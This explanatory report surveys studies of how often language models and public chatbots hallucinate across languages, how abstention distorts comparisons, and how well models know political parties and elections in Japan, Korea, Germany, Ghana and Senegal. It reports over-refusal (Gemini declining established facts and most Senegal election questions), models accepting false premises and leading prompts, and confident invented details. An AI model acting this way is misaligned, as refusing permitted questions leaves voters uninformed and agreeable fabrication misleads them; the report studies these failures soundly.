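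These rates include more than false statements, because the detector also looks for subjective remarks and claims that nobody could verify from the article. These two types made up about a third of the passages that human annotators marked in the data used to check the detector.

As ul Islam and colleagues point out, models write longer answers in languages they know better, so they produce more hallucinated tokens in those languages even if the rate is no higher. A hypothetical pair of answers shows how the two measures can point in opposite directions:

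| | English answer | Sindhi answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 | 100 |
| False tokens | 32 | 10 |
| Rate | 8% | 10% |

The English answer contains over three times as many false tokens but has the lower rate.

Chataigner and colleagues found the same thing when they asked models to write biographies of 485 well-known people, each with a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages studied. Another model, Mistral 7B, split each biography into short claims and checked them against Wikipedia. When the prompt was in the same language as the biography and the claims were checked against English Wikipedia, English biographies averaged 82 claims, of which 72% were supported. Biographies in low-resource languages, such as Tamil and Swahili, averaged 34 claims, of which 48% were supported. The English biographies therefore had more unsupported claims on average, roughly 23 compared with 18, even though a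 larger share of their claims was supported.

The choice of subjects is one likely reason the rate rose in low-resource languages here but not in the study of 30 languages. The biographies cover the same people in every language, and Americans are heavily overrepresented among them. The 30-language study took its questions from each language's own Wikipedia, so its Sindhi questions differ from its Hebrew ones and may be easier. It also did not measure how much relevant information an answer contains, so a short, vague answer could get a low rate.

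The share of claims that count as supported also depends on the reference text. In languages with a medium amount of text, such as Persian and Hindi, 61% of the claims in the biographies had support in the English Wikipedia, but only 48% of claims in the same biographies had support in the Wikipedia of the language itself. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the quality of the smaller Wikipedias may explain the drop, though Mistral 7B's weaker command of other languages could also contribute. Even when they checked the English Wikipedia against itself, the score was typically between 90% and 100%, so the method finds some errors where there are none.

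### The judge and the questions

The low rate in Sindhi depends on a detector that nobody tested on human-labelled Sindhi. Human annotations exist for only five of the 30 languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the rest, the researchers estimated the detector's precision and recall using errors that GPT-4 had inserted and marked. In those five languages, the detector was much worse at finding the errors humans had marked than those GPT-4 had marked. Even so, the hallucination rates calculated from the two sets of annotations were similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

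That is reasonable support for the method in languages with a lot of text, but weaker support in Sindhi. If the detector misses more real errors in Sindhi than its score on artificial ones implies, the true rate is higher than 5.8%. The detector's training data included machine-translated examples in every language, which should help, since Datta and colleagues found that detectors trained only in English worked badly in other languages. But machine translation is probably less reliable in Sindhi than in German.

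Zheng and colleagues used human judges and a much stricter standard. They translated 500 questions about Singaporean culture into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and language experts assessed the answers. An answer counted as free of hallucination only if it was complete and contained no factual error, even in details nobody had asked for. For example, one question was about the meaning and origins of Singapore's "kampong spirit", the sense of community found in traditional villages. An accurate description that left out the origins would fail, even though it contained nothing false.

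The shares of answers free of hallucination were:

| Model | English | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, tuned on English data | – | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on English data | – | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 42% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CCL-XCoT | 94% | 74% | 63% | 55% |

The first two models had received extra training on Singaporean culture, but only in English, and little of it carried over to other languages. CCL-XCoT, the method in the last row, trains a model to match sentences with the same meaning across languages. It also has the model reason and answer in English before replying in the user's language. Results improved greatly, but nearly half of the Tamil answers still failed.

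Zheng and colleagues report that over 90% of the Tamil hallucinations from models with only the English tuning had nothing to do with the question. The small models' failure rate of 98–99% in Tamil therefore does not mean that they almost always state believable falsehoods. A Tamil speaker would probably notice an irrelevant answer, but might not notice a wrong year or name. After training with the new method, the remaining errors in Chinese and Malay were often subtle ones like these.

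The ranking here did not follow the amount of text in each language either. All the models without CCL-XCoT did better in Malay than in Chinese, even though Common Crawl contains about 60 times as much Chinese. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the words Malay shares with English helped. The Singaporean subject matter may also have helped, since many Singaporean terms, such as *kampong*, come from Malay.

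The type of question can matter even more. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and three of them, including OpenAI's o3, had factual hallucination rates above 80%. Every model made errors on questions with a false premise, while plain knowledge questions caused the fewest errors. In politics, a model may do much better when asked who the prime minister is than when asked why she resigned, if she never resigned.

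Automatic measures can also contradict each other. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) concluded that models hallucinated less in Mandarin than in Hindi or Farsi. Two automatic checks of factual consistency supported this, but the models' Mandarin replies scored low on word overlap with the reference replies.

### How abstention distorts comparisons

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows how much abstention can change a hallucination rate. It includes two small models that knew equally much about the subjects of its questions:

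| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the facts | 39% | 39% |
| Hallucinations | 30% | 59% |
| Abstentions | 31% | 3% |

Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often only because it rarely declined to answer. These rates are shares of all questions. AA-Omniscience's definition excludes questions a model answers correctly, which would make the rates about 49% and 96%.

Hallucination rates are hard to compare between languages if a model abstains more often in one than in another. A survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, reports that Swahili and Yorùbá had the lowest hallucination rates in a test of 18 languages. It suggests that models often responded "I don't know" in these languages because they had seen so little text in them.

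The finding comes from NoMIRACL, a dataset by Thakur and colleagues, and it is narrower than it sounds. NoMIRACL gives a model a question and several passages, and asks whether the passages contain the answer. It reports two rates:

- Hallucination rate = the share of questions *without* an answer in the passages where the model claims there is one
- Error rate = the share of questions *with* an answer in the passages where the model says it does not know

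The hallucination rate does not measure how often a model states false facts about the world. A model that replied "I don't know" to every Swahili question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an error rate of 100%, so a low hallucination rate in Swahili is a good result only if the error rate is low too.

The abstention explanation also comes from the survey, and there are others. For example, Swahili has a small Wikipedia, so searching it may return passages that are obviously off topic and easy to reject.

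More recent work gives little reason to expect models to abstain whenever they are weak in a language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on writing, translation and programming tasks in 203 languages. The models produced incorrect output far more often than they refused. The tests did not include factual questions.

How often models abstain varies with language, but not always in the same direction. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, multilingual models such as Gemma 4 31B recognised the unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly rejected more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. With an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models wrongly rejected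 fewer solvable problems in Greek than in English. If the pattern seen with the warning also holds for factual questions, telling a model to be cautious could make it withhold more correct answers from Greek speakers than from English speakers.

The main studies also differ in how they would treat an abstention. If a model replaced half of its wrong Tamil answers with "I don't know", its hallucination rate would be lower under the token formula, because an abstention adds tokens but no false ones. The rate would stay the same under the standard for the Singapore questions, because a reply that does not answer the question fails just as a wrong answer does. The biography study discarded any reply with fewer than 20 distinct words, which would exclude most abstentions.

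### Newer models and lesser-known subjects

Most of the models above are small or several years old. There appears to be no published figure from 2026 for how often a leading model states falsehoods about local politicians in a low-resource language, and each available result covers only part of that question.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report by the developers of a family of Arabic-focused models, comes closest to measuring how often leading models guess in languages other than English. It used short factual questions in Arabic and English. When they could not give the right answer, two of the three leading models tested almost always guessed in both languages, while the six Jais 3 models mostly abstained in both. This suggests that guessing depends more on the model than on whether the question is in Arabic or English. But the developers were testing their own models, and far more text is online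 in Arabic than in a language such as Wolof.

Other tests show that leading models still know less about local matters. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compared widely documented facts about a region with facts found mainly in local sources. Four leading models were on average 14.5 percentage points less accurate on the local facts, and the gap for open models was 14.4 points. The leading models tended to do better in the local language than in English translation, while most of the open models did worse. Like the Nigerian results from Afolabi and colleagues, these figures count only correct answers, so they do not show how many of the other answers were false and how many were abstentions.

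*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) checked the facts in long answers about subjects of varying popularity. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. Smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on well-known subjects as on rare ones. The study found no clear difference between continents, but it notes that location may matter more at the level of individual countries, as earlier work by Shafayat and colleagues found.

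Answers about a small party are hard to check because reliable information about it may be scarce. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models about concepts that do not exist, so any description they give must be invented. It found that models behave much the same way with invented concepts as with rare real ones. Researchers could ask about invented parties and politicians in Wolof or Sindhi to test how readily a model makes things up in each language, but this would not measure how much it knows about real parties and politicians.

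## Tests of political knowledge without web search

Results on general knowledge may not apply to politics. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked facts that researchers had drawn from GPT-4.1 and found the highest error rate, 27.3%, in statements about politics. Few studies test models' recall of parties and politicians outside the best-documented countries, and even fewer let a model decline to answer.

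In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models without web access about eight parties in Japan and South Korea, and checked the answers against the parties' election manifestos. Neither country is thinly covered and neither language is low-resource, so models probably know less about parties in most smaller countries.

### Ranking parties and rating them

The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders split each manifesto into short statements and assign each statement to a policy category. Attia and Chudziak used the four largest parties from the latest election in the data, which was 2021 for Japan and 2020 for South Korea. They chose ten issues, including the military, environmental protection and the welfare state, and converted each issue's share of a manifesto into one of four levels:

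| Share of the manifesto | Level |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | Not a stated priority |
| 1% to under 5% | Minor emphasis |
| 5% to under 10% | Moderate emphasis |
| 10% or more | Major emphasis or core priority |

Each model answered two kinds of question, each in a separate conversation:

- **Placement:** How much does this party emphasise this issue? The model chose one of the four levels or replied that it did not know.
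- **Ordering:** Which of the country's four parties emphasises this issue most, and which least?

Suppose that 7% of the Japanese Communist Party's manifesto is about the environment, and that no other Japanese party's manifesto reaches 4%. The party's correct placement is then "moderate emphasis", and the party is also the correct answer to "Which party emphasises the environment most?"

Attia and Chudziak left the issue "economic goals" out of the main results. Coders use that category only for general economic statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme gets a low figure. All the models confidently rated it a top priority, which is a reasonable reading of the name. A test can therefore make models look overconfident when its labels are misleading.

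On the other nine issues, the models did well at ordering and badly at placement:

| Task | Models' accuracy | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column shows the score for giving the same answer every time. For exact placement, always answering "not a stated priority" scores higher than all seven models. For ordering, the baseline is easier to beat than it looks, because a single party can be right in only one of the two countries. Always naming the party that most often comes first in each country would score at least 33%, since one of the four parties must come first on at least three of the nine issues. The models still did much better than that. On the six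 issues where the parties clearly differed, they named the right party 69.6% of the time.

Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn which parties give an issue more priority, but not how much priority each party gives it, because of what people write. Articles often say that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but they rarely give the share of a manifesto devoted to it. The incorrect placements support this idea, because they preserved much of the order. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by a model's placements and there was no tie for first, the top party was correct 52.8% of the time, although only 24.3% of the placements behind those rankings were correct. Most of the errors were too high. The models rated an issue as a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the correct figure was 33.7%.

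The researchers then repeated every question with the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt. Placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, which shows that the models could use the scale and that the marking worked. It does not prove that the models had lacked the knowledge, because they now only had to copy a level from the prompt. The question described the levels in words, so a model could have known roughly how much a party writes about the environment but disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a "core priority". Many people might use that phrase for an issue that fills 6% of a manifesto. Attia and Chudziak acknowledge this limitation and propose repeating the test with a finer scale.

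Manifesto shares may also be an unusually hard standard. In a study of European parties by Di Leo and colleagues (2025), cited by Attia and Chudziak, models that saw only a party's name placed it much as experts did but agreed least with manifesto coding. The 22.4% figure therefore probably understates what models know about these parties. Still, models are more likely to answer correctly when asked which party puts most emphasis on welfare than when asked how much emphasis one party puts on it.

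Agreement between a model's answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. When a model's placements distinguished between parties, the party it placed highest was also the one it named in the ordering question 86.2% of the time, which is much higher than its accuracy on either task. The agreement rate also depends on how researchers extract the answers. It fell to 58.0% when Attia and Chudziak searched the models' prose for a party name instead of asking for a labelled final line.

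### Accuracy when attempted

The instructions told the models to say so if they were not confident that they knew a party's platform. Claude Sonnet declined 54.2% of the placement questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined none. The 22.4% figure counts these abstentions as failures, but accuracy when attempted excludes them.

Claude Sonnet was right on 20.8% of all questions and attempted 45.8% of them, so its accuracy when attempted was 20.8 / 45.8, or about 45%. Mistral Large was right on 16.7% and attempted 98.6%, which gives about 17%. The same calculation for every model, using the published percentages, gives:

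| Model | Correct, all questions | Declined | Accuracy when attempted | Attempts at least two levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 20.8% | 54.2% | 45% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 12.5% | 29% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4% | 4.2% | 28% | 26% |
| Cohere Command A | 22.2% | 15.3% | 26% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 0.0% | 25% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.1% | 5.6% | 22% | 40% |
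| Mistral Large | 16.7% | 1.4% | 17% | 32% |
| All seven | 22.4% | 13.8% | 26% | 32% |

Claude Sonnet ranked sixth of seven models on plain accuracy but first on accuracy on the questions it attempted, and it made very few large errors. The five models above it on plain accuracy were wrong much more often, so a score that penalises errors could reverse the order.

This does not necessarily mean that Claude Sonnet could identify which questions it would answer correctly, because each model chose which questions to skip, so the figures for different models cover different questions. The percentages imply that Claude Sonnet got 15 placements right and 18 wrong, and declined 39. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate model overall, got 19 right. If Claude Sonnet would have matched that total by answering every question, it would have got only about 4 of the 39 declined questions right, or 10%, compared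 with 45% of those it attempted, and its abstentions were well chosen. But if it would have got 18 of the 39 right, it was better than the other models at answering the questions, and its choice of which to skip was no better than random.

Making the model guess on the questions it declined would settle this. Attia and Chudziak released their data, so one could also check how the other models did on those questions, which would partly settle it.

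Claude Sonnet attempted only 33 placements, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30% to 62%. That range includes the 37.9% that always giving the same answer scores on the full set. Claude Sonnet was the most cautious model, but it still got 18 of the 33 wrong. Of those errors, 16 were off by a single level.

Attia and Chudziak measured how often models declined to answer under instructions that encouraged declining. They describe the differences in these rates as differences in calibration, but they did not record how confident the models were in each answer, so their results cannot be used to calculate an expected calibration error or an AUROC. Models might also decline less often in ordinary use, because most people who ask a chatbot about a party do not give it such instructions.

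The test was also limited to English prompts. The manifesto data record how much a party wrote about an issue, so a correct answer does not show that a model knows the party's policy on it. The eight parties are among the best known in their countries. Attia and Chudziak left out minor parties because models in a pilot had thin and unreliable knowledge of them, however the questions were asked. The results therefore do not show how often the models would decline a question about a party they barely know.

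### Rumours about North Korea

*Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (Cho, Cho and Seo, 2025) tested five models in March 2024 on North Korea, a country about which much of the writing is false. The models are long outdated, so the error rates are of historical interest, but the study is one of the few to report refusals separately in several languages.

The questions covered 13 topics about North Korea. Seven were false rumours, such as that Kim Jong Un had his uncle fed to starving dogs. The other six were lesser-known facts, such as the country's hidden market economy, although some were out of date or only superficially true. GPT-4 generated candidate topics, and an expert on North Korea selected those with a verifiable answer. Each model answered five times per topic in each language tested. ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet were tested in English, Chinese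 and Korean, Qwen-72B only in Chinese, and Solar Mini only in Korean.

The published accuracy counts refusals as failures, so the last column gives accuracy when attempted:

| Model | Language | Correct, all replies | Refused | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | English | 57% | 5% | 60% |
| | Chinese | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| | Korean | 45% | 12% | 51% |
| Gemini | English | 46% | 40% | 77% |
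| | Chinese | 31% | 42% | 53% |
| | Korean | 40% | 38% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | English | 75% | 8% | 82% |
| | Chinese | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| | Korean | 72% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen-72B | Chinese | 78% | 0% | 78% |
| Solar Mini | Korean | 66% | 2% | 67% |

In English, Gemini appears less accurate than ChatGPT-3.5 if refusals count as failures, but it was right more often when it answered. Its refusals are weak evidence that it could detect gaps in its knowledge, because it refused some questions about well-established facts, such as the existence of the Arirang Mass Games, a huge gymnastics display. The other models never did this. Cho and colleagues attribute it to strict safety rules on sensitive subjects, so the topic, rather than a lack of knowledge, probably triggered many of the refusals.

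The three models tested in every language were all most accurate in English when they answered. The gaps between languages varied widely, and Claude's overall accuracy was only three points lower in Korean than in English. Qwen, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than the other models. With 13 topics, one topic can change a score by almost 8 points, so small differences mean little.

Cho and colleagues also measured consistency. For each topic, they divided 1 by the number of different kinds of reply a model gave to the same question, then averaged the results across topics. Claude's consistency was 0.92 in Chinese and 0.81 in English, although it was much less accurate in Chinese. Using agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence could therefore have given Claude a higher score in the language where it was wrong more often. Part of the difference in consistency comes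 from refusals, which count as another kind of reply and which Claude gave only in English.

On the six lesser-known facts, Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 were both perfectly consistent in English and 83% accurate, so each was right all five times on five topics and wrong all five times on the sixth. In Chinese, each was wrong all five times on two topics. Asking the same question repeatedly could not have exposed any of these errors.

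Models generally did worse on false rumours than on true statements. One rumour was that the pop star Hyon Song Wol had been executed, although she visited South Korea in 2018. The models repeated stories like this even though news outlets had published corrections. Cho and colleagues suggest that the false reports may have outnumbered the corrections. This differs from the problem of rare facts, because the training data may contain the false claim many times.

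The prompts about rumours began with "Apparently", which invites agreement and so made the rumours harder to reject. The prompts about lesser-known facts began with "I heard that". A model that agreed with everything would have got most of the lesser-known facts right and all the rumours wrong. The prompts also asked each model how confident it was, but the published results include no comparison of stated confidence with accuracy.

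### German parties

Germany, whose politics are very well documented, provides a comparison. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, tested how well 39 models could identify parties' positions on political proposals. The correct answers came from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online tool that compares voters' views with the parties' own replies. The test covers 64 parties, four federal elections from 2013 to 2025, and 4,788 positions. Given a prompt in German, a model had to state for each position whether the party agreed, disagreed or took neither side.

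DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini shared the top score of 67.1%. The same group's follow-up paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), reports that always answering "agree" would score 47.5%. The best models scored about 20 points above that but were still wrong on a third of the positions. Larger models usually did better, but GPT-4o scored 62.4%, less than the smaller GPT-4o Mini. The median score among small European models was 31.2%, about what random guessing among three options would give.

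These scores cannot be compared directly with those for Japan and South Korea, because agreeing with a proposal is different from emphasising an issue. But they show that models can be unreliable about what individual parties want, even in a well-covered country. Most of the best-performing models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The average also combines major and tiny parties, and the published results don't show how accuracy differed between them. The difference may be large, since Lerner and Yvon found that models predict some parties' texts much better than others'. On the other hand, 67.1% may overstate what the models remember, because a model that knows only that a party is on the far left can guess its position on many proposals. Guessing would be harder in a country where parties divide by region or by loyalty to particular leaders, or where party names don't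 indicate their views.

The test gave models no way to abstain. "Neither" was the correct answer for 12.8% of the positions, so a model that chose it whenever it was unsure would usually have been marked wrong. Guessing was the better strategy, as it is in the accuracy rankings that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

A model that knows a party's position may still fail to correct a user who has it wrong. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked GPT-4o and two small models about four large German parties, using direct questions and questions with a false premise. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD does favour them, but Llama 3 8B accepted the premise and replied that many voters were angry about it. Replying that it did not know enough would have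 counted as a correct rejection of the premise. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that the models had significant difficulty rejecting false beliefs.

### Filling gaps with familiar patterns

Models can also write a convincing political explanation from general patterns, without knowing what happened in a particular country. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official reasons for each. Another model then compared the generated reasons with the real explanatory documents and scored them from 1 to 5.

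The three strongest models averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, and the three Llama models between 3.75 and 4.0. Proposals that put EU directives into Romanian law or changed procedures were easiest, averaging 4.53 across all the models. One of the hardest, at 3.93, set aside money for a particular religious institution. The reasons for adopting an EU directive follow a standard form that is common in the models' training data, while the reasons for the religious funding depend on domestic politics. When the reasons depended on domestic politics, the models gave plausible but incorrect ones.

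Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for matching the facts, because it included invented article numbers, wrong dates and institutional references that did not exist. A legislator's assistant might accept these details because the rest of the document looked competent.

The study is a limited test of knowledge because the models received the text of each law and had to write an explanation whether or not they knew the background. The scores also fall in a narrow range, since the judging model never gave less than 3, and longer answers tended to score higher. Still, the study suggests that a high average score on Romanian politics can come mainly from the parts that resemble politics elsewhere.

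In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested associations instead of facts. They gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the name of a party or leader in the United States or India, and asked which sentence was more logically plausible. The sentences provided no evidence for either choice, so declining to choose would have been reasonable. Yet between 92% and 100% of responses showed a biased association, depending on the model and question set.

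The models linked Democrats with positive descriptions 600 times and Republicans 48 times. Their associations with Indian parties were more mixed, and the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the division is sharper in the American results because Western text dominates the training data. Neither sentence in a pair was the correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the models know more about American parties than Indian ones. But they show that a model may express a firm preference between two parties when given no facts to support one. A model that does not know which of two parties faced a corruption inquiry could use the same associations to answer.

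### The missing test

Some tests of political knowledge cover almost every country. V-Dem, a research project on democracy, asks experts to rate matters such as media bias against the opposition. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produce such ratings for 171 countries in 2023, and found that they generally did so very well. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated the exercise with other models, giving them only the country's name, the year, and the question with its scale. All of these models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year.

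One would expect that result if models rely on older descriptions of a country, since last year's rating is still right wherever nothing has changed. But a model can often guess how free a country's press is from the country's general reputation, which does not help it name the fisheries minister.

There appears to be no published test of whether models can name ministers or legislators in Africa, the Pacific, Central Asia or the Caribbean without searching the web, or whether they abstain when they can't. The closest studies each leave out part of the problem:

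- The African politics questions of Afolabi and colleagues cover only prominent facts.
- *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026) takes its questions from school tests in Kyrgyzstan. It has 440 questions on Kyrgyz history, but it measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions and is not a test of current officeholders.
- *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) had models score political actors in regions with little data from their own knowledge. The instructions told them to give an independent view and not to look for a "correct" answer.
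- Zhu (2026), in *PolitNuggets*, included 200 cabinet members from outside the United States, but the models could search the web.

Searching also changes the kind of error in Zhu's results. When the best system started with a minister's Wikipedia page and looked for further facts, about 87% of the events it reported for the non-American politicians were correct, but it found only 62% of the known events. It mostly left facts out, whereas models answering from memory often invent them.

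Tests are lacking partly because correct answers to check models against are hard to find. Attia and Chudziak chose Japan and South Korea because they were the only non-Western Asian democracies for which the Manifesto Project had coded enough elections. Someone has to collect and check a country's political records before researchers can test models on them, and a country with few of these records probably also has little political text for models to learn from. Tests are therefore likely to be missing for many of the countries that models have learned least about.

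Much of the data needed to test models on ministers already exists. Zhu drew the cabinet members from WhoGov, a database with names and basic details of more than 58,000 cabinet members around the world from 1966 to 2023. Researchers could use it to ask models which post a minister held in a given year, without web access but with the option to abstain, and then report accuracy and abstention for each country. The database would not help with legislators or with anyone appointed after 2023.

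## Tests of public chatbots on elections in smaller countries

Public chatbots can often search the web, so they do not have to rely on what a model learned in training. A chatbot could in principle read this morning's news from Dakar and name a minister who took office yesterday. Several organisations have checked how well this works by asking chatbots about real elections. Such audits test what a voter would actually read, which depends on the model's memory, its search results and the company's rules on political topics. They usually can't show which of these caused an error, and few report whether the chatbots searched at all:

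| Subject of the questions | When tested | Answers graded | Evidence that the chatbots searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, general election | November 2024 | 220 | Links to sources were rare |
| Senegal, legislative election | October 2024 or April 2025 | 140 | None reported |
| Sri Lanka, local elections | April 2025 | 192 | Some answers linked to web pages |
| World news, asked in 18 countries | May–June 2025 | 2,709 | Most answers had links |
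| Hungary, parliamentary election | March 2026 | 200 | None reported |
| Scotland, parliamentary election | March 2026 | About 375 | One of the five services summarises search results |
| Voting rules in ten US states | June 2026 | 1,800 | Search was on, but some answers cited nothing |

### How a chatbot searches, and where the search fails

Retrieval means fetching documents for a model to use in its answer. Suppose a voter in Senegal asks in Wolof which parties are standing in their area. A typical chatbot would work through these steps:

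1. Decide whether to search or to answer from memory.
2. Write a search query.
3. Find web pages that match the query.
4. Choose the pages, or passages from them, that seem most relevant and reliable.
5. Compose an answer, ideally with links to the pages.

Many chatbots let the model decide whether to search the web, so a model that is overconfident about an old fact may not look for a newer one. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on voting rules in US states with web search switched on. Some answers still cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only about a third of those answers were accurate and complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The scoring may partly explain these low rates, since an answer sometimes had to point to an official source to count as complete.

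The search query is another risk, because a model that turns a Wolof question into an English query will mostly find English pages, which may not cover a local race. None of the audits recorded the queries, but journalists at Georgia's public broadcaster saw results that fit this pattern. They took part in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which journalists asked chatbots to use reporting from the journalists' own outlets where possible. The Georgian team found that few chatbots did so consistently, and that most answers relied on widely available English summaries.

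A chatbot that searches the web well can still fail if the information it needs is not online. *Biased by Design?* (2025), a study by the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International, tested chatbots before Sri Lanka's local elections. The election commission's website had no up-to-date list of candidates at the time, and the chatbots gave names from earlier elections instead. A search engine returns the closest match it has, which may be a page about the last election if the country has few political websites.

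Chatbots can choose the wrong pages even when good ones exist. In the EBU's study, Perplexity listed nine pages from a Belgian broadcaster under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The others included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by quoting a satirical radio programme as if it were news. Ki and colleagues found that when pages in two languages disagree, models tend to follow the one in the language of the question. A Wolof speaker may therefore get an older or less reliable version of events than an English speaker.

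A shortage of pages also makes it easier to plant false ones. A *data void* is a topic on which little authoritative information exists. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, cite the institute's earlier research showing that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting data voids. They saw no sign of this in their own test. On ordinary questions about voting, about 85% of the models' citations were to government sites or civic nonprofits. But American election offices publish a great deal, and there might be no accurate page to counter a false story about a small party in Lesotho.

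Finally, a model can draw the wrong conclusion from its search results. When the Georgian broadcaster asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A chatbot could likewise report that a minister is still in office because it found no article about a resignation. Models also misreport texts more often in some languages than in others, as Thoresen and Smart found for Icelandic, so a chatbot that finds the right page in Wolof may still give the wrong answer.

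### Senegal and Ghana

AfricTivistes, a pan-African pro-democracy organisation, worked with Democracy Reporting International to test five chatbots on Senegal's legislative elections of November 2024. They asked 14 questions in French and Wolof, for a total of 140 answers. AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions* gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

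| Chatbot | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Off-topic | Not attempted | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 9 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 28% |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude | 6 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| Gemini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 2 of 2 |
| All five | 30 | 25 | 37 | 8 | 40 | 30% |

Of the 140 answers, 30 were fully correct. The chatbots did not attempt 40 questions. Gemini accounted for 26 of these, and it usually pointed users to reliable sources instead. It seems to have been refusing the topic, because a model that abstained only when its knowledge was weak would probably have answered more than two of 28 questions. The other four chatbots attempted 98 questions and answered 28 (29%) correctly.

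AfricTivistes reports that 41% of the French answers and 47% of the Wolof answers were wrong or partly wrong. With 70 answers in each language, that is 29 in French and 33 in Wolof, and chance alone could produce a much larger gap. Because the totals include Gemini's refusals, the percentages understate how often the chatbots were wrong when they answered. Gemini made no errors, and the other four chatbots had error rates of 52% in French and 59% in Wolof.

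AfricTivistes' figures combine each chatbot's results in the two languages, so Wolof may have affected some chatbots much more than the small average gap suggests. One chatbot could have done much worse in Wolof while another did slightly better. Finding out would take many more questions.

The date of the test is also unclear. AfricTivistes gave it as October 2024 in *AI in Elections and the challenge to information integrity* (2025) and as April 2025 in *Bots Do Lie* (2025). The date affects how to interpret the errors, because in October the campaign was under way and details were still changing, but by April a chatbot that searched the web could have found months of reporting on the vote. AfricTivistes notes that none of the chatbots took account of recent political developments in Senegal. They may not have searched, or they may have found only old pages.

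AfricTivistes' own summary does not fully match the counts above. *AI and Elections* (2025) describes ChatGPT-4o and Claude as performing relatively well and ChatGPT-4o mini as the worst. But Copilot gave the most correct answers, and ChatGPT-4o mini gave as many as Claude with fewer errors. The ranking may reflect the consistency and completeness of the answers, which AfricTivistes also assessed, but it is a poor guide for voters choosing a chatbot.

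Differences between languages are clearer in Ghana. A few weeks before the general election of December 2024, Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots* put 11 questions to four chatbots in English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga. The questions included how to register, when polling stations open and whether Ghanaians abroad can vote by post. Of the 220 responses, 24% were fully correct, 46% were wrong and 19% were refusals. Excluding refusals, about 30% were fully correct, the same as in Senegal.

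The 11 questions were the same in every language. ChatGPT answered eight correctly in English, two in Akan and none in Ga. Claude answered nine correctly in Akan, nine in Dagbani, six in English, four in Ewe and none in Ga. With so few questions, a difference of three correct answers could easily be due to chance, but ChatGPT's drop from eight in English to zero in Ga is very unlikely to be.

Some of these failures would not mislead a voter. Democracy Reporting International found that many answers in Ga and Ewe were barely coherent, so a reader would notice the problem. The same is true of the irrelevant Tamil answers that Zheng and colleagues got from small models. But Democracy Reporting International also described ChatGPT and Copilot as often overconfident, giving long answers with wrong details.

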